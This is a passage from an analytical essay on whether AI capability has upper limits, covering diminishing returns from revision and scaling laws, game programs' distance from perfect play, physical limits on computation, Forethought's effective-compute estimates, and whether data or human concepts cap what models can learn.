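Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, apply the argument to coding agents that revise their own work. They prove that if quality has a fixed ceiling, the gain from each round of revision must shrink to zero, and that if every round adds at least some fixed amount, no fixed ceiling can hold. Both proofs are elementary, and a computer has checked them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say the real difficulty is in the assumptions. Above all, the first result assumes that quality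 has a maximum, which is untrue of an open-ended goal.

They also ask what could raise a coding agent's ceiling. The trained model may stay frozen while the agent rewrites the software around it, such as its tools and tests. For example, an agent that writes a better testing script can find corrections it previously couldn't check. They expect this to delay the levelling-off but not prevent it, because they assume that a frozen model has an ultimate ceiling whatever its tools. Choosing the best answer from several agents doesn't raise the ceiling either, because the result is never better than the best single agent could reach.

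The levelling-off can also come entirely from the marking scheme. Suppose tasks come in infinitely many levels of difficulty, and an AI masters one more level every year. Level 1 is worth half of the marks, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth and so on, so that all levels add up to 100%. The AI scores 50% after the first year, 75% after the second and 99.9% after the tenth. The eleventh year adds only 0.05 percentage points, even though the AI still masters one level a year. A different marking scheme would not help, because no scheme can give infinitely many levels equal marks that add up to 100%.

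If the examiner instead replaces each level the AI masters with a harder one, the set of tasks is no longer fixed and Majumdar's proof no longer applies. The AI might score 50% every year and still improve without end, or it might get stuck on the next level forever. The proof doesn't show which will happen, and the score can't show it either unless somebody measures how hard the new tasks are.

Difficulty can be measured even for tasks that no person or AI can yet solve. Hernández-Orallo's method generates a sequence from a hidden rule, so the answer is known in advance. The difficulty, in bits, is the number of bits needed to describe the rule to the reference model plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the effort of finding the rule by systematic search. In a first trial with twelve language models, performance fell as the estimated difficulty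 rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The questions that were too hard for the strongest model ranged in difficulty by about 190 bits, so a systematic search would take about 10^57 times as much effort for the hardest of them as for the easiest.

The scale has no upper limit, so there may always be harder questions to test AI with, but that doesn't show that any AI will be able to answer them.

### How far above people the limit could be

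None of these results shows how close human intelligence comes to any upper bound. In 2007 Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score on their measure of intelligence, and they thought some learning algorithms might score about as well. Arguments about human ability therefore come from biology, computing and history.

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They argue that AI has advantages over humans that grow with computing power. An AI's owner can run it faster, enlarge its working memory or copy it together with everything it has learned, and thousands of copies can pool their experience. None of this is possible with human brains. These advantages make a plateau exactly at human level seem like an odd coincidence, but how much each one would improve performance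 is unclear. For example, if an AI programmer cannot solve a problem, a thousand copies of it may also fail.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we were able to. Evolution also worked under constraints unrelated to the limits of intelligence: a larger brain needs more food, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that returns on intelligence had not collapsed by the time humans evolved. The human line went from ape-like ability to science in a few million years, with brains that grew only about fourfold and no sign that each improvement had become drastically harder to find. This counts against the objection that evolution may have stopped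 enlarging the brain because extra intelligence was no longer useful enough. It is evidence for some room above human level, but it covers only a small range of intelligence, and nobody can extrapolate from it to a brain a million times larger.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no higher kind of intelligence than the human kind, because people have already crossed a threshold of universality. A basic computer can run any program that a more advanced one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people can likewise, in principle, understand anything that can be understood, using tools to make up for any advantage an AI might have in speed or memory.

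The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the phrase "enough time". Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* considers a person who carries out an AI's program by hand with paper and pencil. The person would eventually produce everything the AI produces, without needing to understand any of it, so in one sense the two are equally capable. But Foresight Institute estimates that the person would be perhaps a quadrillion times slower, taking about 32 million years to do one second of the AI's work. Deutsch may be right that no idea is beyond human understanding, but a programmer could still lose every contract to a much faster machine. The definition of superintelligence requires only better results in less time, and differences in speed and memory could be enough for that.

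Others, including the neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle, accept that AI will surpass people but expect its intelligence to approach an asymptote, a value it gets ever closer to without passing. There is a simple argument for this view in the same paper-and-pencil thought experiment. If better programming could raise an AI's intelligence per operation without limit, a sufficiently clever program would run in real time even on paper, which is absurd. Foresight Institute concludes that intelligence per operation has an upper bound.

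This argument is convincing for any fixed job, because every job takes at least one step. But it limits efficiency, so an AI can still become more capable by using more operations. Foresight Institute also supports the conclusion with the intuition that every well-defined problem has an optimal algorithm, but Blum's problems, which have no fastest program, are counterexamples.

Learning from data is a better example of an asymptote. Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction inside AIXI, learns any computable rule behind a sequence of ones and zeros while making no more mistakes than roughly the length of the rule in bits. Suppose a programmer has to work out an undocumented file format whose rule takes 200 bits to state. Solomonoff induction would make at most about 200 mistakes. If an AI makes 250, even much more intelligent successors could reduce that number very little. They could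 still be much faster, since Solomonoff induction is incomputable.

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argues that a mind is always specialised for a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive. He also argues that a better brain alone would achieve little, because most human problem-solving depends on language, books and tools that civilisation built up over thousands of years. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom have exceptional achievements, which suggests that circumstances limit what people achieve.

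Yudkowsky replied in the same year that brains shaped by life on the savannah have sent spacecraft to the Moon, so skills can carry over to very different environments. AI systems can also use the books and tools of civilisation, and a programming AI works in the environment that its training data describe. Chollet's argument is stronger against the idea of a lone program that reaches superintelligence just by thinking. His point about circumstances applies to programming when progress depends on an experiment or a user's opinion, but much less to finding a faster algorithm, which needs only computing time.

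### Unpredictable systems and low ceilings

Even if intelligence has no limit near human level, performance on some tasks does. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes two ways this can happen. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The paper's main examples of the second kind involve chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

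Weather forecasts for the next few days have steadily improved, but Heninger and Johnson report that beyond about ten days, the simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Suppose, for illustration, that errors grow tenfold every five days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely then extends the forecast by five days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by only 30 days, from ten to 40. The next 30 days would require another factor of a million. In general, the length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

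Precision has a limit because the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics sets a minimum error at the scale of atoms. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos can amplify this error to everyday scale surprisingly fast. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. If so, each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the last, and the example above is too optimistic.

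A superintelligence may still be able to predict a chaotic system's averages when individual events are unpredictable, as climate scientists do, and it might find patterns that people have missed. Heninger and Johnson warn that predicting averages can also fail, because in some systems the averages change chaotically too. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

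Programmers mostly avoid this problem because digital computers store exact values. A chaotic formula run twice from the same starting bits gives the same result both times, even after a billion steps, so an AI can replay a failure as often as necessary. The limits are lower for software that depends on the outside world. Even flawless code can't reliably forecast rain in one town 60 days ahead if the atmosphere isn't predictable that far out, and the same may be true of programs that predict share prices.

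### How close game programs are to perfect play

Games such as chess and Go have a perfect strategy, which a program with unlimited computing power could find by working through every line of play. Researchers can therefore estimate how far the best players are from perfect play, but they cannot make a similar estimate for intelligence in general.

In some games, the upper limit of skill is known. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007, after 18 years of computation, that draughts on the 8-by-8 board is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, was already close to that standard. He lost fewer than ten serious games in more than forty years, so a superintelligence would have had little room to outplay him. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues presented a program for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. They computed that the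 best possible counter-strategy wins on average about a thousandth of the basic bet per hand against it. A lifetime of play would be too short to distinguish that from breaking even.

Chess is too large to solve, except for positions with at most seven pieces. Some of those positions take more than 500 moves to win, and no person can follow the reasoning behind the moves. For the full game, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth compared players' moves with a strong engine's choices and calculated the average loss per move at each rating level. Extending this relation to a loss of zero gives perfect play a rating of roughly 3600 Elo. By that estimate, Stockfish 13, rated 3547, is about 50 points short of perfect play and could expect to score 42% against a perfect player.

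That figure is best treated as a rough guide, because the engine that judged the moves makes mistakes too, and people and computers are rated in separate pools. Later engines have passed 3600 on some computer rating lists, which could not happen if the figure were an exact ceiling on the same scale.

Elo differences also shrink when most games are drawn. Most experts believe that chess, like draughts, is a draw with perfect play. An engine that drew 98 out of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other two would be only 7 Elo points behind. Computer tournaments now start games from lopsided positions to get decisive results, which widens the differences between engines again. So even though chess has a definite upper limit, how close engines appear to be to it depends on how they are tested.

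Go players measure differences in skill by handicap stones, extra moves that the weaker player gets at the start. Before computers overtook them, professionals commonly guessed that a perfect player could give them about three stones. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. The guess may have been too low, since Fine Art was presumably not perfect.

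Later work showed that a Go program can be far better than any human against normal opponents and still be far from perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an AI solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The AI won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by luring it into losing a large ring of stones, although the AI otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Ratings from ordinary games can therefore greatly understate how far a program is from perfect play.

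### How far programming resembles a game

Some programming tasks have a best possible solution. If the specification is complete, the machine is fixed and the program may not exceed a certain length, then only finitely many programs are possible, and at least one of the correct ones is the fastest. For example, 22 comparisons is the minimum that suffices to sort any ten items. For slightly larger problems, the best program exists but is infeasible to find, as with perfect play in chess. There are about 10^241 possible programs of 100 bytes, and because of undecidability, no general method can rule out all the incorrect ones.

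Security in particular resembles Go. Attackers look for weaknesses that ordinary use doesn't reveal, so a program that has worked well for years may be as vulnerable as KataGo was. An AI could write excellent code by every usual test and still be far from the upper limit in security.

The comparison between programming and chess fails in other respects. The rules of chess define winning, whereas a programmer often has to work out what the customer wants, and two good programmers may reasonably build different things. A chess program that plays perfectly cannot improve, but a programmer who finishes one job perfectly gets another, usually harder, and can use the finished program as a tool for it. Compilers made operating systems practical to write, and operating systems made larger programs possible. Each well-defined job may have its own ceiling, but programmers keep adding new jobs, and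 the proofs that gains must shrink apply only to a fixed list of jobs.

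## Physical limits and the distance to them

Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, store and communicate, whatever program it runs. Most of these limits are so far above today's hardware that AI could improve enormously before reaching them. The possible gains from better software are much less certain, because no law of physics fixes them.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much in the form of heat:

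E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this limit by pushing a tiny glass bead between two positions in a laser trap. The heat released came closer to Landauer's value as they erased the bead's position more slowly.

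On Earth, cooling the computer doesn't get around the limit. At 3 kelvin, the minimum heat from each erasure is a hundredth of what it is at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, so the total energy needed is the same. Cooling helps only where the surroundings are cold too, as in deep space.

Reversible computing might get around Landauer's limit, which applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, loses information because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. In 1980 Tommaso Toffoli described a gate that loses none. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third if both are 1, so using it twice restores the original bits. Charles Bennett had already proved in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. It keeps every intermediate result,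 copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the intermediate results without losing information.

Reversible computing takes about twice as many steps and much more memory. The known circuits also save energy only when they run slowly. Running them at a tenth of the speed cuts the energy per step about tenfold, but finishing in the same time then takes about ten times as many circuits. Reversible computing would therefore replace a fixed limit on energy with a trade-off between energy, hardware and time. Correcting errors would still erase bits, which uses energy.

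### Limits on speed, memory and size

Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on speed in 1962. In quantum mechanics, a system needs energy to change quickly from one distinguishable state to another, and a mass m contains at most the energy mc². Dividing by Planck's constant h gives the maximum rate:

rate = m × c² / h = 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more careful version in 1998 that allows four times as many changes of state. A current AI chip performs a few times 10^15 additions or multiplications a second, so the limit is about 35 orders of magnitude away. Engineers are unlikely to get near it, because the computer would have to turn its whole mass into energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer of this kind in a one-litre box would be at hundreds of millions of degrees.

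Bremermann's limit rules out finding good programs by trying them all, even on the best hardware that physics allows. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit since the Earth formed, would have processed about 10^92 bits. The number of possible 39-byte programs is larger.

Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E can hold at most this much information, where ħ is h divided by 2π:

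I = 2π × R × E / (ħ × c × ln 2) bits

By Bekenstein's formula, one kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres can hold at most 2.6 × 10^42 bits of information. A 100-terabyte drive holds about 10^15. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary size could hold about 10^31 bits. The bound matters for AI mainly because it is finite. A fixed stock of hardware can hold only finitely many programs, so its performance on any task with a definite score has a ceiling, though the formula doesn't show how high that ceiling is.

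Engineers already have to design around the speed of light. A signal needs at least one nanosecond to travel 30 centimetres. A processor running at 3 gigahertz completes a cycle in the time light takes to travel 10 centimetres. A signal to the opposite side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, or 200 million cycles, and one across the Earth's orbit takes about 17 minutes. A computer the size of the inner solar system could run vast numbers of AI programmers in parallel, but these delays would force them to work mostly independently. Such a computer would be no faster than a small one at a calculation in which every step depends on the one before.

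### How much better and more numerous chips could become

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought estimate the total distance to such limits in effective compute. They put it at about 12 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for making more chips with energy captured on Earth. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another 9, for a total of 32. An earlier version of the note put software at 13, with a range of 9 to 17. They describe the note as rough, and its three parts are not equally well supported.

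Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill base their chip estimate on Landauer's limit, which they round to 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, and they allow 10 to cover intermediate steps. This gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put today's chips at 10^13, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The research group Epoch AI, which they cite, estimates that present chip technology can achieve only about 2 of those orders of magnitude.

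The starting figure is slightly high. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 3 × 10^12 per joule. Later chips approach 10^13 per joule only by using 4-bit numbers. Measured from the H100, the distance would be 7 orders of magnitude.

The assumptions about the limit are more optimistic. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers begins with 64 AND gates, each of which loses information, so using only 10 erasures would require partly reversible circuits. Ordinary switches also need more energy than Landauer's minimum to be reliable. Heat flips a switch by accident with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E is only kT ln 2. Reducing that probability to one in 10^15 takes about 50 times as much energy, and ordinary circuits lose all of it each time they switch. With 100 such switches per operation, the maximum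 would be about 7 × 10^16 operations per joule, only 3.8 orders of magnitude above today's chips. An improvement of six orders of magnitude would therefore require a different kind of computer as well as better manufacturing.

The estimate for chip production is based on how much energy could be available to run the chips. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the world's energy supply by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of 5.5 orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space could multiply that by another billion.

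These figures describe what sunlight would permit, which is far more than anyone plans to build. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A society that wanted to keep its farms and forests would stop well below that level.

### How far AI is from learning as efficiently as a person

The software estimate is larger than the chip estimate but has much weaker support. It starts by comparing training an AI with raising a person. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, take 10^24 operations. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, which is 100,000 times as many. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, software could therefore improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. They add 4 to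 10 orders for ways to improve on the brain, which gives a range of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and training it almost certainly took far fewer than 10^29 operations. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*), but reports about the hardware allow a rough calculation. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this was OpenAI's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. *GPT 6*, an unofficial fact sheet, dates pretraining to roughly January to July 2026.

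If 100,000 chips ran at 40% of their top speed for six months, they performed about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. Extra chips, 8-bit arithmetic and the later stages of training could raise the total to perhaps 10^28. The same 100,000 chips, running at the same 40%, would have taken about 30 years to perform 10^29 operations.

The assumption extended a trend that later broke. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Two more hundredfold steps would have brought GPT-6 to 2 × 10^29, but by the calculation above it used only about 80 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI also estimated that data centres planned for 2030 could power training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations, so a later model may still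 be trained at the scale assumed for GPT-6.

With 1.6 × 10^27 operations instead of 10^29, the gap between GPT-6 and a human learner shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.2, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 to about 10. OpenAI would then have reached this level of ability with less computing power than Forethought expected, and less software progress would remain. But the correction holds only if GPT-6 is about as capable as a human expert. If it is less capable, the remaining gap is larger. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge.

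The figure for the human brain is no more certain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 review of methods for estimating the brain's computing power found answers mostly between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, which changes the gap by up to a factor of 100 either way. People and AIs also learn different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. A person who took in one piece of information a second for 30 years would have a ten-thousandth as many, but nobody knows as many facts as GPT-6.

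Counting only a lifetime of learning also leaves out the evolution that produced the brain. Counts of training compute have a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, for instance, counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. The existence of humans therefore proves that a very efficient learner is possible, but it doesn't show how much work it would take to design one.

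### How far learning could surpass the brain

The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from a companion paper by Davidson and Houlden, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They list seven ways in which an AI could learn more efficiently than a person and guess how much each is worth:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
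| Learning from much more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

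The largest gain, which also has the clearest reasoning behind it, would come from giving a smaller network much more training. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that a language model makes the best use of computing power when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). The brain has around 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. If the same rule applied to brains, the smaller network could do as well as the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

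Multiplying the low guesses gives a factor of about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude. The high guesses give 14 orders, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted twice. They then add 2 to 6 orders for the gap between AI and human learning, assuming that developers use 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can do all AI research. This gives a total of 6 to 16 orders, starting from that AI. A version of their model that starts with the AI of 2025 uses 9 to 19, compared with 9 to 15 in the note on physical limits.

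Readers objected that even 6 to 16 was too narrow. They asked why a better learning algorithm should give at most a 30-fold gain, when nothing in the paper rules out 300 or 3 million and the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people with relevant expertise, asked them to guess, and had others review the results. He agreed that the figure for a better algorithm was especially poorly grounded and that the true range of uncertainty was much wider than the model's.

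The objection is sound. The guesses are still some evidence, since the experts might have found no way to improve on the brain but found several. But the upper end was cut from 14 to 10 on a judgement about plausibility, so it cannot serve as a limit. One reader noted that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so very large gains have happened before.

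Such gains in AI software have less historical support. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and they know of no example of a much larger gain over any period. This evidence is about reaching a fixed level of ability with less computation, whereas their estimate is about how much more ability the same computation could produce. The difference matters for a gain of 12 orders of magnitude. Matching GPT-6 with that much less computation would mean training it in seconds on a single chip, which is hard to believe. Using all the original chips to train something far better than GPT-6 is easier to imagine, but there is no existing system to compare it with.

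### What the extra effective compute might achieve

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) converts the distances into jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If ability keeps responding to effective compute as it has in recent years, software could provide about four such jumps, chip technology two, and chip production two to five. That is a strong assumption over 23 or 32 orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether ability will grow linearly, exponentially, or at some rate in between as effective compute grows exponentially.

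Chess shows how badly such an extrapolation can fail. At the historical rate of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, 12 more orders of magnitude would raise Stockfish 13 from 3547 to about 6450, although perfect play is probably worth only around 3600. Brute-force programming has no nearby ceiling, but its returns are very poor. Each extra byte multiplies the number of possible programs by 256, so all 32 orders of magnitude would extend an exhaustive search by only 13 bytes. How much an AI programmer would gain from more effective compute depends on how much better its methods are than brute force, which can't be inferred from the physical limits.

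Progress could also stall long before it reaches any of these limits. Forethought sets aside human constraints such as regulation and estimates only how much progress is possible. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that research gradually becomes less productive as software approaches its limit, but they warn that this could be wrong in either direction. Research might become much harder while the limit is still many orders of magnitude away, for example because the next improvements require experiments too large for the available chips. Or it might stay as productive as it is now until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

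## How returns from training diminish

Physical limits are far away, but developers can already measure how the returns to computing power diminish. They train many models with different amounts of computation, record how well each does, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the results. Computation improves today's models at three stages, and its returns diminish at each for different reasons. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and code. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks that a computer can mark. When someone uses the model, it can reason for longer or try several answers.

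### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

During pretraining, a model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction would mean a loss of zero. A loss of 1.97 is equivalent to guessing among e^1.97 ≈ 7.2 equally likely tokens.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for the Chinchilla paper of 2022 and fitted their losses with this formula:

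loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. E is the loss that would remain if model size and data were both unlimited.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the formula with those constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop before it reached the best values.

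| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The two fits give similar losses for the Chinchilla model itself, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original fit puts its loss at 1.92, which is 0.23 above that fit's predicted floor. The corrected fit puts it at 1.97, only 0.16 above its own floor. A small change in how well a formula fits existing models can greatly change the floor it predicts.

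Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides extra computation between model size and data in the best way, the corrected formula implies that each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss above E:

| Training computation | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (6 × 10^23 operations) | 1.974 | |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 0.053 |
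| 100 times as much | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.863 | 0.023 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | |

Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by only two-thirds as much. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the loss is still 0.046 above its estimated floor, E. That gap is only about 1.5 times the standard error of E, which is 0.03.

Later researchers have kept some of this and changed the rest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter under three ways of counting parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that the constants shift when the fit measures errors in the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. In one test, its error on the runs farthest from the fitted data was about a sixth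 of Chinchilla's, though in another the two errors were almost equal. The fitting is also delicate. The standard procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), starts from 4,500 different guesses and keeps the best result.

### What the irreducible loss limits

E is greater than zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", even a perfect model can only spread the probability over many names. In code, one programmer may call a variable "total" and another "sum". A model that can't tell which name comes next has a higher loss, even though the code would work with either.

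E therefore limits how well a model can predict what people wrote, not how well it can program, and it differs between kinds of text. Predicting a text can require more skill than writing it. In a 2023 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a list in which each product of two primes comes before the primes. The author only had to multiply, but the predictor has to find the factors, which is far harder. A model that reached E on all human text would in some respects be far more capable than the people who wrote it.

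### Why a steady fall in loss can look slow, fast or sudden

A program usually works only if many decisions are all correct. Suppose a model gets 10% of its decisions wrong, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a third of the errors, as it does for the loss above E. If the decisions are independent, the success rates are:

| Increase in computation | One decision | Program with 10 decisions | Program with 100 decisions |
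|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 times | 95.6% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 98.0% | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.1% | 92% | 41% |

The same improvement looks like a slowdown in the second column and an acceleration in the last. It can also look like a sudden jump. On a test of 100 long programs, the first model and a somewhat better one would almost certainly both score zero, and only a later model would begin to solve any. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly because of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

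Real programming tolerates more errors, because a programmer can run the code and fix mistakes. Success rates are also less regular, since one missing idea can make every attempt fail. So nobody can convert a predicted loss into a rate of working programs without separately measuring how the two are related.

### Whether developers will run out of data

Making the best use of more computation requires more data, but Genewein and colleagues point out that models have been growing faster than the supply of new text. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

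At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about 17 times the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The data term in the Chinchilla formula would then be 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla itself. If the formula held at that scale, which nobody has tested, there would be little left to gain from predicting human text by the time it ran out.

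Code is scarcer. The Stack v2, a large public collection released in 2024, contains about 900 billion tokens after filtering. If the same constants applied to code, the data term would be 0.09, so more code would still help considerably. Models also learn about programming from manuals, forums and textbooks, and can train on the same code several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data are almost as useful as new data, after which the benefit fades.

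Developers can also train models on text that models produce, but doing this carelessly makes the models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model learns only from the previous one's output, rare material disappears and errors accumulate. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse doesn't happen if the generated text is added to the human text instead of replacing it.

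Even if training on generated data doesn't cause collapse, it improves a model only if the data is better than what the model would normally produce. Genewein and colleagues compare the process to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that used search to find better moves than it would have chosen without it, then trained on those moves. A language model can likewise use extra computation to produce a better answer, and its successor can be trained on the result.

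Code suits this method because a computer can run each solution and discard those that fail tests. But the quality of the data depends on the tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to a hard problem and 10 are correct. If the tests wrongly accept 1% of the other 990, about half of the solutions that pass are wrong. That share rises on harder problems, because fewer of the model's solutions are correct.

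### Whether human concepts cap what a model can learn

Even unlimited human text might not be enough. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote Genewein and colleagues' study, argues that an "abstraction barrier" prevents computation alone from discovering fundamentally new concepts, because someone with experience of the world must first connect symbols to physical reality. Today's models inherited concepts such as force and causality from people who worked them out through observation and experiment. If Lerchner is right, models can recombine these concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot go beyond them.

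Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics.

That is plausible, but the example doesn't separate a lack of concepts from a lack of observations. The physicists who developed those theories knew about anomalies in Mercury's orbit and the light given off by hot gases. Nobody had measured either before Newton, so a brilliant person with only the old books would have failed too.

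AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. It learned chess without human games, and in 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that were absent from human play. Four grandmasters who studied examples became better at solving positions that involved these concepts. But AlphaZero started with the exact rules of chess, so it never had to form concepts from raw observations of the world.

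An AI may also achieve a great deal by recombining old concepts. Anthropic's 3SUM algorithm, for example, combined ideas that specialists already knew. Even if such a barrier exists, it could therefore be well above human performance.

The barrier is less of a threat to programming than to physics or biology, because programmers can test a new way to organise data just by running code. Software that has to model the physical world is an exception.

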